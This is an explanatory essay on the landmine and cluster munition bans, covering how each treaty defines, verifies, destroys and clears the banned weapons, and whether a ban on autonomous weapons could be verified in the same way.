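# Banning a class of weapon: the landmine and cluster munition treaties, and whether a ban on autonomous weapons could be verified

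## Rules on use and bans on weapon types

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 and the Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 each prohibit one type of conventional weapon altogether. A state that joins either treaty gives up the weapon in war and in peace, destroys its stock, clears contaminated land under its control and agrees to help people the weapon has injured. For more than a decade, governments have also discussed new law for autonomous weapons, which attack targets that no human has individually chosen. Whether a ban on these weapons could work as the two older bans do depends partly on how other states would find out whether a party had complied.

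### Mines and cluster munitions

An anti-personnel mine is an explosive charge that soldiers place on, under or near the ground and that goes off when a person steps on it, touches it or comes close. Armies lay mines to slow an enemy or guard a position, so a mine has to stay armed for as long as the enemy might come. Many mines cannot switch off afterwards, and a farmer can set one off just as a soldier can. At least 58 states and territories still have such mines in the ground, some of them from the two world wars, according to Global Issues' *UN urges adherence to mine ban treaty* (2026). Mines also harm people who never step on one, since a single suspected mine is enough to keep a family off a whole field. The states that drafted the Mine Ban Treaty wrote in its preamble that mines obstruct economic development and hold back the return of refugees (UN Mine Action Service, *Convention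 on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*).

A cluster munition is a larger shell, rocket or bomb that opens and releases submunitions, small explosive charges that scatter over a wide area. During the strike they hit whoever is in that area. Many fail to explode on impact, as the aid organisation DanChurchAid noted in September 2026, and can kill for years. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which assists war victims and promotes the law of armed conflict, calls the cluster munition "the weapon that keeps on killing". According to the 2026 background sheet of the Convention on Cluster Munitions, parties have destroyed 1.5 million munitions and 178.5 million submunitions, or about 119 submunitions per munition. If one in twenty failed, an average munition would leave about six unexploded on the ground.

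Leftover mines and submunitions do much the same harm. A mine that kills a farmer in peacetime is working as its makers intended, while a submunition that does so failed to explode when it should have. A more reliable fuse would therefore reduce later deaths and injuries from submunitions, though the strike would still cover a wide area. On a mine, it would only make the weapon more effective. According to the demining charity MAG, civilians made up 84 per cent of the people killed or injured by mines and other explosive ordnance in 2025.

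### Restricting the use, or banning the weapon

International humanitarian law limits how parties fight in an armed conflict, and it covers every weapon, including those that no treaty mentions. The rule of distinction, which the preamble of the Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) restates, requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct their operations only against the military ones. The rule of proportionality forbids them to attack a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The rule on precautions requires them to do what is practicable to spare civilians, for instance by giving a warning or choosing a different weapon. Each of these rules calls for a judgement about particular people in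 a particular place. A gunner shelling a barracks can make that judgement just before firing, but a soldier laying a mine has to make it weeks or decades before the explosion, without knowing who will be there.

Governments have tried two kinds of rule to deal with this gap. A use restriction leaves a weapon lawful but limits where, when or against whom a force may use it. A category ban forbids a type of weapon altogether, including its production and possession. Governments adopted both kinds of rule for anti-personnel mines in under two years, so mines are a convenient case for comparing the two.

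The restriction on use came first and belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN framework treaty with separate protocols for different kinds of weapon. One of the original protocols dealt with mines, and as the landmine problem grew worldwide, the parties negotiated a stricter version, adopted on 3 May 1996. The amended *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1996) applies the general rules of humanitarian law to the moment when a soldier lays a mine. It treats a placement as indiscriminate if it is not directed at a military objective or would probably cause excessive civilian harm, and it adds technical conditions.

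One condition is that an anti-personnel mine must return a signal to ordinary detection equipment at least as strong as that from 8 grams of iron, because a clearance team with metal detectors can miss a mine made almost wholly of plastic. An army may keep long-lived mines inside a marked perimeter, with a fence or similar barrier and soldiers monitoring the area, provided that it clears them before leaving or hands the area to another state's forces that accept the same duties. Mines laid outside such an area must destroy themselves, as must all anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance.

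The protocol requires at least 90 per cent of activated mines to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a back-up, such as a battery that runs flat, so that no more than one in 1,000 activated mines still functions as a mine after 120 days. If an army scatters 10,000 mines, up to 1,000 may remain after 30 days, and up to 10 may still be live after 120 days. If 1,000 do remain and none of them blows up later, the back-up has to disable at least 990. The disabled mines still contain explosive, and a clearance team that finds one can hardly assume that its battery is dead.

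*CCW Amended Protocol II*, a summary by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, describes the protocol's rules as ones that "regulate, but do not ban" the use of mines. Parties also may not transfer mines whose use the protocol prohibits, and they undertake to exercise restraint in transferring other mines. But a state may still make anti-personnel mines and stockpile as many as it likes.

The exceptions show where such a regime is weakest. An army no longer has to maintain its fences and patrols if enemy action forces it out of the area and makes compliance impossible. The force that takes over must then protect civilians from the mines "to the maximum extent feasible", but little may be feasible during an offensive. The protection therefore depends on order along a front line, and armies often lay minefields where they expect that order to break down. States could also declare that they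 would defer some of the technical requirements for older mines for up to nine years after the protocol entered into force on 3 December 1998, which allowed delays until December 2007.

Many governments wanted a total ban in 1996, but the CCW's parties could not reach consensus on one. Supporters negotiated a ban outside that framework, and the Mine Ban Treaty opened for signature in Ottawa in December 1997. Its first article obliges each party "never under any circumstances" to use anti-personnel mines, to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, retain or transfer them, or to help anyone else do so. The treaty makes no exception for self-defence or for well-run minefields. Parties may, however, keep the minimum number of mines they need for training in detection, clearance and destruction, and may transfer mines for destruction.

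An army lays 500 detectable mines along a riverbank, puts up a fence and warning signs, posts sentries and removes every mine before it withdraws. It has complied with the 1996 protocol if the river is a proper military objective to defend and the expected harm to civilians is not excessive. The Mine Ban Treaty, however, prohibits laying even one of these mines, and the army's government had already broken that treaty by keeping them for use in war.

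Supporters of restrictions argue that harm to civilians comes largely from careless use and from mines that stay active indefinitely, and that rules aimed at those causes let armies keep a weapon they consider useful. States that would never sign a ban may accept such rules, and some protection is better than none. Supporters of a ban argue that a retreating unit will not stop to check the fences around its minefields, and that outsiders cannot tell whether it has. Neither problem arises if the mines do not exist. However, a ban does nothing to the arsenals of states that stay out, and several of the largest military powers have not joined the Mine Ban Treaty.

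A treaty banning cluster munitions followed eleven years later, and it repeats the first article of the Mine Ban Treaty almost word for word. The table lists the main terms of both treaties.

| | Mine Ban Treaty | Convention on Cluster Munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted | Oslo, 1997 | Dublin, 30 May 2008 |
| Opened for signature | Ottawa, 3 December 1997 | Oslo, 3 December 2008 |
| In force | 1 March 1999 | 1 August 2010 |
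| States parties in 2026 | 162 | 112 |
| Prohibited acts | Use, development, production, acquisition, stockpiling, retention, transfer, and assistance with any of these | The same |
| Destroy stocks within | 4 years | 8 years |
| Clear contaminated land within | 10 years, extendable | 10 years, extendable |
| Help for victims | States able to do so assist care, rehabilitation and reintegration | Each state provides for victims in areas it controls |

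Each state's deadlines run from the date the treaty enters into force for that state. A state party is legally bound by the treaty, and a state that has only signed is not a party. This is why two totals circulate for the cluster munition treaty, 112 and 124. The charity Humanity & Inclusion reports 112 parties and 12 further signatories. The mine treaty had 166 parties before a recent run of withdrawals, according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*. Five states left, and Lebanon joined on 1 May 2026, as the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Lebanon Joins Global Anti-Landmine Treaty, Reinforcing International Norm in Challenging Times* (2026) announced. That leaves 162, the total given in DevelopmentAid's *UN report warns of persistent anti-personnel mine use and urges treaty adherence*.

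### Autonomous weapons and the problem of checking

The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, an advocacy paper of June 2026, describes autonomous weapons as weapons that select and apply force to targets without human intervention. A person activates the weapon, but its sensors and software then determine what it strikes. The ICRC warns that the user will probably not know who or what that will be, or when or where the strike will happen. The person who lays a mine is in a similar position. But an autonomous weapon can also move and search, and its software may distinguish between kinds of target, which a pressure fuse cannot do.

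A remotely operated weapon is also uncrewed, but a human at a distance commands every attack. A drone with a camera and an explosive charge could be either remotely operated or autonomous. It is remotely operated if a pilot watches the video, picks out a truck and orders the strike. It is autonomous if the pilot launches it towards a stretch of road and the onboard software compares the video with stored images of trucks, then steers the drone into the first match. The airframe, camera and charge can be identical in both cases. People watching from the ground would see no difference, and the wreckage might not show one either.

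The ICRC sees the loss of control over force as the underlying problem. A commander who cannot foresee a weapon's target will struggle to apply distinction or proportionality, and software that uses artificial intelligence can make the weapon's behaviour harder to predict. The ICRC favours a two-tier approach, now under discussion in the CCW, rather than a ban on every autonomous weapon. This approach would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and restrict the others by type of target, area, duration and scale of use. It would therefore combine a ban with use restrictions, and whether a state could lawfully own an autonomous weapon would depend on the type.

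Any such rule raises the question of verification, which means collecting and analysing information to judge whether a party keeps its treaty obligations. The information may come from the party's own reports, other governments, or experts who visit a site, and is useful only if it helps distinguish compliance from a breach. Checking a restriction on how mines are used means establishing what happened at a particular minefield, such as whether it was fenced and watched in a given month. The evidence is scattered over a war zone, and some of it soon disappears. With a category ban, much of the evidence is the weapon itself. Parties to the Mine Ban Treaty must report the number, types and, if possible, lot numbers of the mines they hold, and later how many they have destroyed. A government can lie in these reports or hide a depot for years, but a mine found in a depot is hard to explain away,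 and a destroyed mine cannot be used again.

The landmine and cluster munition treaties rely heavily on the fact that people can see, count and destroy the objects they ban. On an autonomous weapon, the banned feature may be a piece of code, which an engineer can copy, delete or reinstall in minutes without changing the rest of the machine. It is therefore unclear what a party would have to destroy, or how anyone else could know that it had done so.

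## Defining the banned weapon

A category ban applies even to weapons in storage, so a government must be able to tell from the weapon itself whether it has to destroy it. Both treaties define the banned weapon in Article 2. The Mine Ban Treaty defines it by what sets it off, and the Convention on Cluster Munitions mostly by the number, weight and equipment of the submunitions inside.

### What sets off an anti-personnel mine

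The Mine Ban Treaty, as published by the UN Mine Action Service (UNMAS), defines an anti-personnel mine in two steps. A mine is a munition designed to be placed under, on or near the ground or another surface and set off by the presence, proximity or contact of a person or a vehicle. It is an anti-personnel mine if it is "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person" and will incapacitate, injure or kill someone.

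The words about placement exclude shells and grenades, including duds. A farmer's plough can set off an unexploded shell, but its makers meant it to explode on arrival. The words about the trigger cover pressure plates, tripwires and infrared beams, so a manufacturer cannot escape the ban by changing the sensor. The definition does not depend on how long the mine stays active or how easily a detector finds it, so it also covers mines that meet the 1996 protocol's conditions.

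A charge that a soldier fires by hand remains lawful, even if it lies buried beside a path and kills in the same way. The ICRC's guide to the treaty describes anti-personnel mines as "victim" actuated, in contrast to most other weapons, which someone has to aim and fire. When a soldier watches the path and presses a switch, the person on the path has not set off the charge. The soldier can also see who is coming and hold fire if it is a child, which removes much of the objection to mines.

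The US Army's Spider system is a borderline case. Its ground units hold small grenades and throw out tripwires. According to Defense Industry Daily's *Along Came A Spider*, a touched wire sends an encrypted signal to an operator with a laptop, who decides whether to fire. Spider also had a "battle override" mode, in which a touched wire fired the grenades automatically. That mode made Spider a munition exploded by a person's contact, which the treaty forbids. The United States has not joined the treaty, but the Army removed the mode. Before Spider entered service, the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, reported that a human controlled every engagement. According to C4ISRNET's *New Spider munition upgrades keep humans in the loop* (2018), the Army relies on that control to distinguish Spider from what it terms "victim-activated systems". C4ISRNET added that the distinction holds only while the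 human stays in the loop and somebody collects the devices afterwards.

The word "designed" makes the definition depend on the device, not on the plans of whoever lays it. That works less well when someone alters a weapon after it leaves the factory. Canada's implementing law therefore covers mines "designed, altered or intended" to explode in this way, which clearly includes a vehicle mine that a soldier has rigged to go off under a footstep. People use the label "improvised bomb" both for home-made mines and for bombs that someone detonates by remote control, and the ICRC has noted confusion about which of them the treaty bans. Article 2 covers a home-made mine if its victim sets it off.

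### Vehicle mines that a person can set off

Armies protect vehicle mines with anti-handling devices, which explode the mine when an enemy engineer tries to lift it. Because the engineer is a person, the main definition alone might make every such mine an anti-personnel mine. Under an exception in Article 2, a mine designed for vehicles "as opposed to a person" does not become an anti-personnel mine merely because it has an anti-handling device. The treaty defines that device as one that activates when someone tries to "tamper with or otherwise intentionally disturb the mine".

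The word "intentionally" came from Norway. Landmine Monitor's *Antivehicle Mines with Antihandling Devices* includes an account of the Oslo negotiations of September 1997 by Stephen Goose, a delegate of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. The draft covered only devices that react to tampering. Britain proposed adding "or otherwise disturb", which would have extended the exception to devices that go off when someone stumbles over the mine. Norway added "intentionally" to limit the wording to deliberate disturbance, and Britain accepted this the next day. The United States wanted the definition to cover its mixed systems, which pack anti-personnel and anti-tank mines into one canister, but the other negotiators refused. Australia later asked the conference to recognise a consensus that the treaty prohibits vehicle mines that function as anti-personnel mines, and by Goose's account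 nobody objected. Goose was a campaigner with a stake in this reading, but the treaty does include Norway's word.

Campaigners conclude that a device that fires when a child brushes against the mine is not an anti-handling device under the treaty. The exception then does not cover the mine, which counts as an anti-personnel mine whatever its label. Human Rights Watch's *Antivehicle mines sensitive fuzes or handling devices* (2002) applies the same reasoning to the main fuze. A tilt rod, for example, is an upright stick that fires the mine when a vehicle pushes it over, but a person walking through tall grass can push it over too.

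The wording also supports an opposing argument. The maker of a tilt-rod mine meant it to destroy vehicles, and a walker who sets it off does so by accident, so one can argue that it is designed for vehicles "as opposed to a person". The dispute is over whether "designed" refers to the maker's intent or to what the mechanism will foreseeably do.

Governments have acted on both views. The United Nations (2001) recorded that some had banned and destroyed vehicle mines that they judged to be as dangerous to civilians as anti-personnel mines. The ICRC (2006) found that most of the parties that had spoken on the matter considered vehicle mines with sensitive fuses banned, while several disagreed. It counted pressure fuses that fire at less than 150 kilograms as sensitive, but the treaty contains no such figure. Landmine Monitor listed well over a hundred suspect vehicle mines and fuses from parties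 and signatories, and for many of them it had too little data to judge what force would set them off.

### Why the cluster munition treaty permits no failure rate

The governments that launched the Oslo Process in February 2007 aimed to prohibit cluster munitions that "cause unacceptable harm to civilians", so they had to decide which ones did. Almost all were willing to give up older types with many submunitions and no self-destruct mechanism. Some governments and manufacturers wanted to exempt newer submunitions that self-destruct, or any type that fails no more than, say, 1 per cent of the time. A limit on the failure rate is appealing because it deals directly with the duds that kill people after a war and gives manufacturers a reason to build better fuzes.

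The test case was the M85, an Israeli submunition that many considered the most reliable of its kind. In *M85*, King, Dullum and Østern (2007) compared its performance in trials with what Israel's 2006 war with Hezbollah left on the ground in southern Lebanon. An M85 weighs 292 grams, and an M396 artillery shell carries 49 of them. As an M85 falls, a ribbon and the spin from the shell arm its fuze, which also lights a slow-burning charge. The M85 should explode on impact. If it does not, the charge should set it off a few seconds later.

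Estimating a failure rate after a war is difficult because the army that fired the shells seldom publishes how many it used. King and colleagues worked out the number of M85s fired at selected strike sites from the empty shells and tail sections that searchers counted there. A clearance team looked for duds on and below the surface. Three sites gave firm results.

| Place | M85s fired | Duds | Failure rate |
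|---|---|---|---|
| Lebanon, site CBU 804 | At most 196 | At least 19 | At least 9.6% |
| Lebanon, site CBU 805 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| Lebanon, site CBU 601 Alpha | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |
| Norwegian trials, 2006 | 9,408 | 104 | 1.11% |

These figures leave out shells that opened too low or hit the ground unopened. At CBU 601 Alpha, three such shells left another 43 duds, and counting them would raise the failure rate there to 25 per cent. But the sites came from a list of places where people had already reported duds, which would have excluded any strike that left none. At another site, a demining organisation estimated a failure rate of only 1.5 to 3 per cent, though it expected a fuller search to find more duds. The three sites therefore do not give an average for the whole war, but they show that the M85 could fail about ten times as often in the field as in a careful trial. British troops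 had used it in Iraq in 2003, assuming that 0.74 per cent would fail. A Norwegian bomb disposal specialist who worked there recalled two to four duds per shell, or 4 to 8 per cent.

The Norwegian trials took place on flat ground covered with hard gravel, where an impact fuze works well, so they hardly tested the back-up. It came into play for only 35 of the 9,408 M85s and worked 26 times. Without it, the failure rate would have been 1.38 per cent instead of 1.11. The back-up cannot work unless the M85 has armed, and 95 of the 104 duds had not armed. On mud or in dense vegetation, more impact fuzes fail, so the back-up is needed more often.

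A limit of 1 per cent would also have been very hard to enforce. The failure rate depends on the ground, the gun crew and the age of the ammunition as well as on the submunition. Even in the Norwegian trials it rose to 1.47 per cent with the largest propellant charge, so a government could have passed or failed the same stock by choosing how to fire it. Test results also vary by chance. If each M85 fails independently, 104 duds in 9,408 are consistent with a true rate between about 0.9 and 1.3 per cent, a range that includes the proposed limit. Some manufacturers preferred to count only "hazardous" duds, meaning those that had armed, and quoted 0.06 per cent for the M85. But King and colleagues report tests in which rough handling armed and then detonated duds that had been unarmed.

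Even a limit that every submunition met would have left many duds, because armies fire so many submunitions. The local demining authority estimated that Israel fired about four million submunitions of all types into southern Lebanon, and a 1 per cent failure rate would have left 40,000 duds. Norwegian People's Aid, the humanitarian organisation that published the study, campaigns against cluster munitions, but one co-author was chief scientist at Norway's military research establishment. Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-release* (2025) states that the study informed the 2008 negotiations and maintains that no submunition since then, on the market or in development, changes the main findings.

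### The five tests

The Dublin Diplomatic Conference adopted a definition without any percentage. A cluster munition is a conventional munition "designed to disperse or release explosive submunitions each weighing less than 20 kilograms". The definition leaves out munitions that release flares, smoke or chaff, those that produce electrical or electronic effects, and those made only for air defence. Article 2(2)(c) adds one more exclusion, for munitions that meet all of the following conditions:

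- The munition contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature, which makes it permanently inoperable when an essential part, such as a battery, runs out.

A munition that fails any one of the conditions is a cluster munition, even if it meets the others. *Munitions Employing Sensor-fuzed Submunitions* (Jenzen-Jones, 2021) applies the conditions to several weapons whose submunitions carry sensors. The table lists three of those results and adds the M396 shell.

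| Condition | M396 shell with M85s | CBU-105 bomb | SMArt 155 shell | BONUS shell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than ten submunitions | No: 49 | No: 40 | Yes: 2 | Yes: 2 |
| More than 4 kg each | No: 0.292 kg | No: 3.4 kg | Yes: 6–7 kg | Yes: 6.5 kg |
| Detects and engages a single target | No: explodes on impact | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Electronic self-destruction | No: slow-burning charge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
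| Electronic self-deactivation | No: mechanical fuze | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cluster munition under the treaty | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The most contentious result is the ban on the American CBU-105, a bomb that carries too many submunitions, each 0.6 kilograms too light. It releases ten canisters, each of which throws out four disc-shaped submunitions that detect vehicles with infrared and laser sensors. A disc that finds no target destroys itself within seconds, and if that fails, its battery should run down within minutes. The bomb steers towards its target area, whereas the SMArt 155 and BONUS shells are unguided. Jenzen-Jones considers it the most precisely delivered of the weapons in the study.

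Critics quoted by Jenzen-Jones argue that the limits on number and weight are largely arbitrary, since neither can be shown to prevent area effects or make duds less dangerous. They have a point about the exact figures, since it is hard to see why nine submunitions should be acceptable and ten should not. But a limit on number does cap how many duds one munition can leave. A shell with two submunitions leaves at most two, whereas an M396 can leave 49. An army could still fire more shells, but sensor-fuzed shells are expensive. A 2002 Pentagon memo put the SMArt 155 at $50,000 to $60,000 each. The weight limit rules out small bomblets like the M85, which are easy to pack in large numbers and easy for a child to pick up.

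### The exemption for weapons that find their own targets

The German SMArt 155 and the Franco-Swedish BONUS are not banned as cluster munitions, partly because their submunitions select their own targets. A gun crew fires the shell towards an area where they expect armoured vehicles. The shell releases two submunitions above that area, which spin as they descend so that their sensors sweep the ground in a narrowing spiral. A SMArt submunition comes down on a parachute and searches about 35,000 square metres with infrared sensors and radar. A BONUS submunition has small wings, falls at 45 metres a second and covers about 32,000 square metres in under four seconds.

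The electronics compare sensor readings with stored target profiles. The second version of BONUS measures an object's shape with a laser and its heat with an infrared sensor, and rejects anything too high, too low or too wide. If both readings match, the submunition fires a metal slug through the vehicle's roof. Otherwise it destroys itself. The crew chooses the area and time, but no human picks out the vehicle or approves the shot, so these submunitions are a simple kind of autonomous weapon.

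The treaty requires this feature in any weapon it exempts. A shell with two heavy submunitions and every electronic safeguard would still be a cluster munition if the submunitions exploded wherever they landed. The negotiators were trying to prevent indiscriminate area effects, and a submunition that attacks one vehicle causes fewer of them than one that sprays fragments over a field. Norwegian People's Aid, which opposes cluster munitions in general, lists sensor-fuzed weapons among the alternatives that armies should buy.

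However, the condition does not require the target to be military. A bus is a single target object, just as a tank is. Jenzen-Jones reports that older models still in service have only a limited ability to distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones, and that newer models do better. NDIA's *155 BONUS* (2002), a manufacturer's presentation, reports that 25 submunitions fired in tests with targets in their search areas made 19 target detections and 3 false alarms. Ukrainian forces have used SMArt shells in combat against Russia, according to The Armourer's Bench's *Top Attack SMArt155 In Ukraine*.

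### What a technician can measure

Most of the five conditions can be checked by examining the shell itself. A technician can open it, count the submunitions, weigh one, and look for the battery and the self-destruct circuit. Technicians in two rival countries should get the same answer without needing to know who owns the shell or what the owner means to do with it. Article 2(2)(c) does mention a purpose, "to avoid indiscriminate area effects and the risks posed by unexploded submunitions", but the shell must have the listed features to qualify, whatever the manufacturer says it intends.

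Many anti-personnel mines are easy to identify, since a technician can press the pressure plate or pull the tripwire and see whether the fuze fires. Parties to the Mine Ban Treaty must also report the technical characteristics of the mines they hold and, as far as they know, of those they have produced. They must give at least the dimensions, fuze, explosive and metal content, and colour photographs. These details are mainly meant to help clearance teams, but others can use them to match a mine found in a field to a type that a government has declared.

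Vehicle mines are hard to classify because the landmine treaty sets no numerical threshold. Even if a technician establishes that a fuze fires at 120 kilograms, governments can still disagree about whether the mine was "designed" to be set off by a person. A threshold of 150 kilograms would have been as arbitrary as the cluster munition treaty's figure of four kilograms per submunition, but it would have settled most arguments about pressure fuzes. Tilt rods and tripwires would have needed a separate rule.

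Definitions based on physical features also leave gaps. The cluster munition treaty covers only submunitions that work by detonating an explosive charge, so it does not cover the Russian 9M22S rocket, which scatters about 180 incendiary elements, or the American CBU-107 bomb, which drops 3,772 metal rods. One Russian incendiary bomb comes with three kinds of submunition, and Jenzen-Jones concludes that the treaty bans the two that contain a bursting charge and permits the third.

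The condition on detecting a single target object is the hardest to check by physical inspection. A technician can find the sensor and the processor, but the profiles stored in the electronics determine what the submunition will attack. This rarely matters for the treaty, because most cluster munitions already fail the conditions on number or weight. Spider would have been just as hard to judge by counting and weighing, because switching to "battle override" did not change its grenades or tripwires.

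## What parties must destroy, clear and pay for

The prohibitions bind a new party immediately, and its deadlines for destroying stockpiles and clearing land start then too. The duty to help victims has no end date. Parties have done best at destroying stockpiles, but have often needed far longer than the ten years allowed to clear their land.

### Taking part through others

Neither treaty lets a state exempt itself from a clause when it joins. Besides giving up the weapon, a party must never "assist, encourage or induce" anyone else to do what the treaty forbids.

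The duty not to assist causes much argument because many parties have allies that still own the weapons. In August 2026 the US State Department notified Congress of a planned delivery of almost 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Turkey to Ukraine. Turkish, Bulgarian and American companies were to carry out the delivery, according to Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), the German summary of the campaign's annual Cluster Munition Monitor. Of the four countries involved, only Bulgaria is a party.

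Under the Convention on Cluster Munitions, a transfer involves both moving munitions into or out of a country and changing who owns and controls them. Some governments infer that passage through a party's territory is not a transfer. Campaigners reply that a party that allows such a shipment through is still assisting the recipient. A company that only arranged the sale would raise a similar question, which its own government would have to answer because both treaties leave each party to punish people under its jurisdiction. Only 33 parties to the cluster munition treaty have passed a specific law, while another 42 consider their existing law sufficient.

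Article 21 of the cluster munition treaty allows a party's soldiers to join operations with a state outside the treaty, even if that state might use cluster munitions. The Mine Ban Treaty has no such provision. The soldiers may not use the weapons themselves, or expressly request them where the choice of munition is theirs alone. An officer could therefore ask an ally for artillery support and leave the choice of shell to the ally. Critics think this undermines the ban on assistance. Defenders of the article say some NATO members would not have joined the treaty without it.

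### Destroying the stocks

The Mine Ban Treaty gives parties four years to destroy their stocks and has no procedure for extending that deadline. The Convention on Cluster Munitions requires a party to mark its cluster munitions, separate them from the weapons it keeps for operations and destroy them within eight years. A party that cannot meet this deadline may ask for up to four more years, and in exceptional circumstances for further extensions of up to four years each. It must explain the delay, list what remains and set out how much it will destroy each year. The other parties decide by majority vote and may grant less time than requested. Bulgaria and Peru have used this procedure.

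The simplest way to destroy mines is to blow them up. A team stacks them in a pit, lays fresh explosive on top so that the blast detonates the whole stack, and fires it from a distance. The team then searches the crater for mines that the blast threw clear. Canada destroyed its stock of 92,551 mines in 1997, before it signed the treaty. Blowing up cluster munitions in the open may scatter some submunitions intact, so specialised plants often take the weapons apart instead. Workers open the casing, remove the submunitions, burn the explosive in an armoured furnace with filters and recycle the metal. The 2008 treaty requires destruction methods to meet international standards for public health and the environment.

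A party's annual reports on mines give the numbers destroyed and describe the methods, sites and safety standards. If a party declared 100,000 mines, destroyed 97,000 and kept 3,000 for training, its figures add up even if it left other mines out of its first declaration, which can happen by mistake. The United Kingdom reported in 2021 that it had found and destroyed cluster munitions it had not known about. Afghanistan finished destroying its known stocks in 2014 and later had to destroy further items.

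By 2026, 94 states had destroyed their mine stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in all, according to Landmine Monitor figures in Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). The totals in Landmine Monitor (2025) were the same, so destruction has largely stopped, though two parties have yet to finish. No party to the cluster munition treaty has a declared stock left to destroy. The campaign counts 42 parties that have finished, while the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *Draft Review Document on the implementation of the Lausanne Action Plan* (2026) counts 41, of which 15 had finished before the treaty bound them. Peru and South Africa were the last to finish, in 2024.

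| | Mine Ban Treaty | Convention on Cluster Munitions |
|---|---|---|
| States that have destroyed their stocks | 94 | 41 or 42 |
| Weapons destroyed | Over 55 million mines | 1.49 million munitions, with 179 million submunitions |
| Parties with stocks still to destroy | Greece and Ukraine | None declared |
| Parties keeping live weapons for training or research | 62 (in 2025) | 6 |
| Parties that have finished clearing land | 32 | 11 |

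Like the Mine Ban Treaty, the Convention on Cluster Munitions lets parties keep some weapons for training, and neither treaty sets a maximum number. During the mine negotiations, delegates spoke of keeping hundreds or thousands of mines, not tens of thousands. In 2025 Bangladesh and Finland each held more than 12,000 mines, and another 21 parties held more than 1,000 each. Germany has the largest holding of live cluster munitions, but its 50 munitions, containing 3,150 submunitions, are far too few to fight a war with.

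It is easier to judge whether a party needs the weapons it keeps from changes in their number than from the number itself. Teams that train with live munitions use them up, as Germany and Sweden reported doing in 2024. The Convention on Cluster Munitions draft lists ten parties with retained munitions, while the campaign counts only the six with working ones. Of the ten, six reported no reduction during the review period. Belgium decided it could train without any and gave up its remaining stock. Angola also disposed of its last 511 retained mines in 2024.

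### The PFM mines of Belarus and Ukraine

Belarus and Ukraine inherited millions of PFM mines from the Soviet Union. Aircraft or artillery scatter these small, winged plastic mines, each of which contains roughly 40 grams of liquid explosive. Technicians cannot safely remove the fuze, and detonating or burning the liquid releases toxic gases, so open pits are a poor way to destroy millions of mines. The job requires a closed, armoured chamber and equipment to clean the exhaust.

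Belarus had about 3.4 million of these mines and a deadline of 1 March 2008 to destroy them, but it could not pay for a suitable plant. The European Union eventually financed one, and Belarus destroyed its last PFM in April 2017, nine years late. Ukraine started with almost twice as many, and its deadline passed on 1 June 2010. It destroyed some with European help, but more than three million remained when Russia launched its full-scale invasion in 2022. A government under invasion has little reason to pay to destroy weapons it might want to use, and Ukraine has since tried to suspend its obligations under the treaty.

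Greece is also in breach. It had the same deadline as Belarus, although its mines were of ordinary types. It sent many of them to a plant in Bulgaria, where an explosion in 2014 killed 15 people and halted the work. In 2024 it began sending mines to Croatia instead, but Landmine Monitor reports that the transfers stopped the following year.

Under the cluster munition treaty, all three states could have asked for more time and would have had to present a timetable. The mine treaty allows no extensions to its deadline for destroying stockpiles. It also sets no new date for a party that misses the deadline, and Greece has now been in breach for more than 18 years. A deadline without extensions may still put more pressure on governments, and most parties did meet it. No party has breached the cluster munition treaty's stockpile deadline, but this does not prove that extensions work better, since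 none had a stock as hard to destroy as PFM mines.

### Clearing the land

A party to the Mine Ban Treaty must identify every area it knows or suspects is mined, and mark, monitor and fence these areas to keep civilians out until it has destroyed all the mines in them. It has ten years to do this, and the other parties can extend the deadline by up to ten years at a time. The cluster munition treaty also sets a ten-year deadline but limits each extension to five years. If new fighting contaminates a party's land with submunitions, the ten years start when that fighting ends.

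Clearance programmes return land to use in three ways. In a non-technical survey, staff interview residents, read military records and map past accidents, and they cancel a suspected area if they find no evidence of explosives. In a technical survey, teams go onto the land with detectors, dogs or machines to find where the contamination begins and ends. In full clearance, teams search every square metre to an agreed depth. The surveys are cheaper than full clearance, and they matter because people often avoid far more land than is dangerous. Parties to the mine treaty released 1,115 square kilometres in 2024, of which 80 per cent needed only a non-technical survey.

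Figures for land can therefore mean very different amounts of work. Clearance teams worldwide cleared 162.88 square kilometres of mined land in 2025 and destroyed 115,453 anti-personnel mines, or one mine for about every 1,400 square metres, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026). Landmine Monitor's figure for the same year is 388.3 square kilometres in 22 parties, as reported in Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026), a Norwegian magazine article. This is more than twice as high, perhaps because it includes land released after a survey. Both figures fell, Landmine Monitor's by 18 per cent and MAG's by more than 7 per cent.

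Croatia declared in 2026 that it had cleared all its known minefields after almost 30 years of work, becoming one of 32 parties to have finished. In 2014 the parties set a goal of finishing all clearance by 2025, but only five more had finished by then. Of the 32 parties that still had a deadline in 2025, 26 had been working for 20 years or more, and at least 14 asked for extensions that year. In practice, the ten-year limit on clearance is a deadline for requesting more time, and a party must explain why it needs it. Twelve of the first 13 requests included a work plan covering several years.

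Eleven parties to the cluster munition treaty have finished clearing their land, and eleven still have contaminated areas. Between 2021 and 2026, only Bosnia and Herzegovina declared completion, and parties submitted 14 requests for extra time. Still, the affected parties released 114 square kilometres in 2025, 15 per cent more than in 2024, and destroyed 64,898 submunitions and other remnants. According to MAG (2026), nine states could finish by 2031 with enough money.

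Parties can fall behind on clearance without neglecting it. In 2024 seven parties to the mine treaty reported more contaminated land than before, because they had found previously unrecorded areas. At least 25 parties have land contaminated by improvised mines, which armed groups lay, and a government cannot send clearance teams into territory those groups control.

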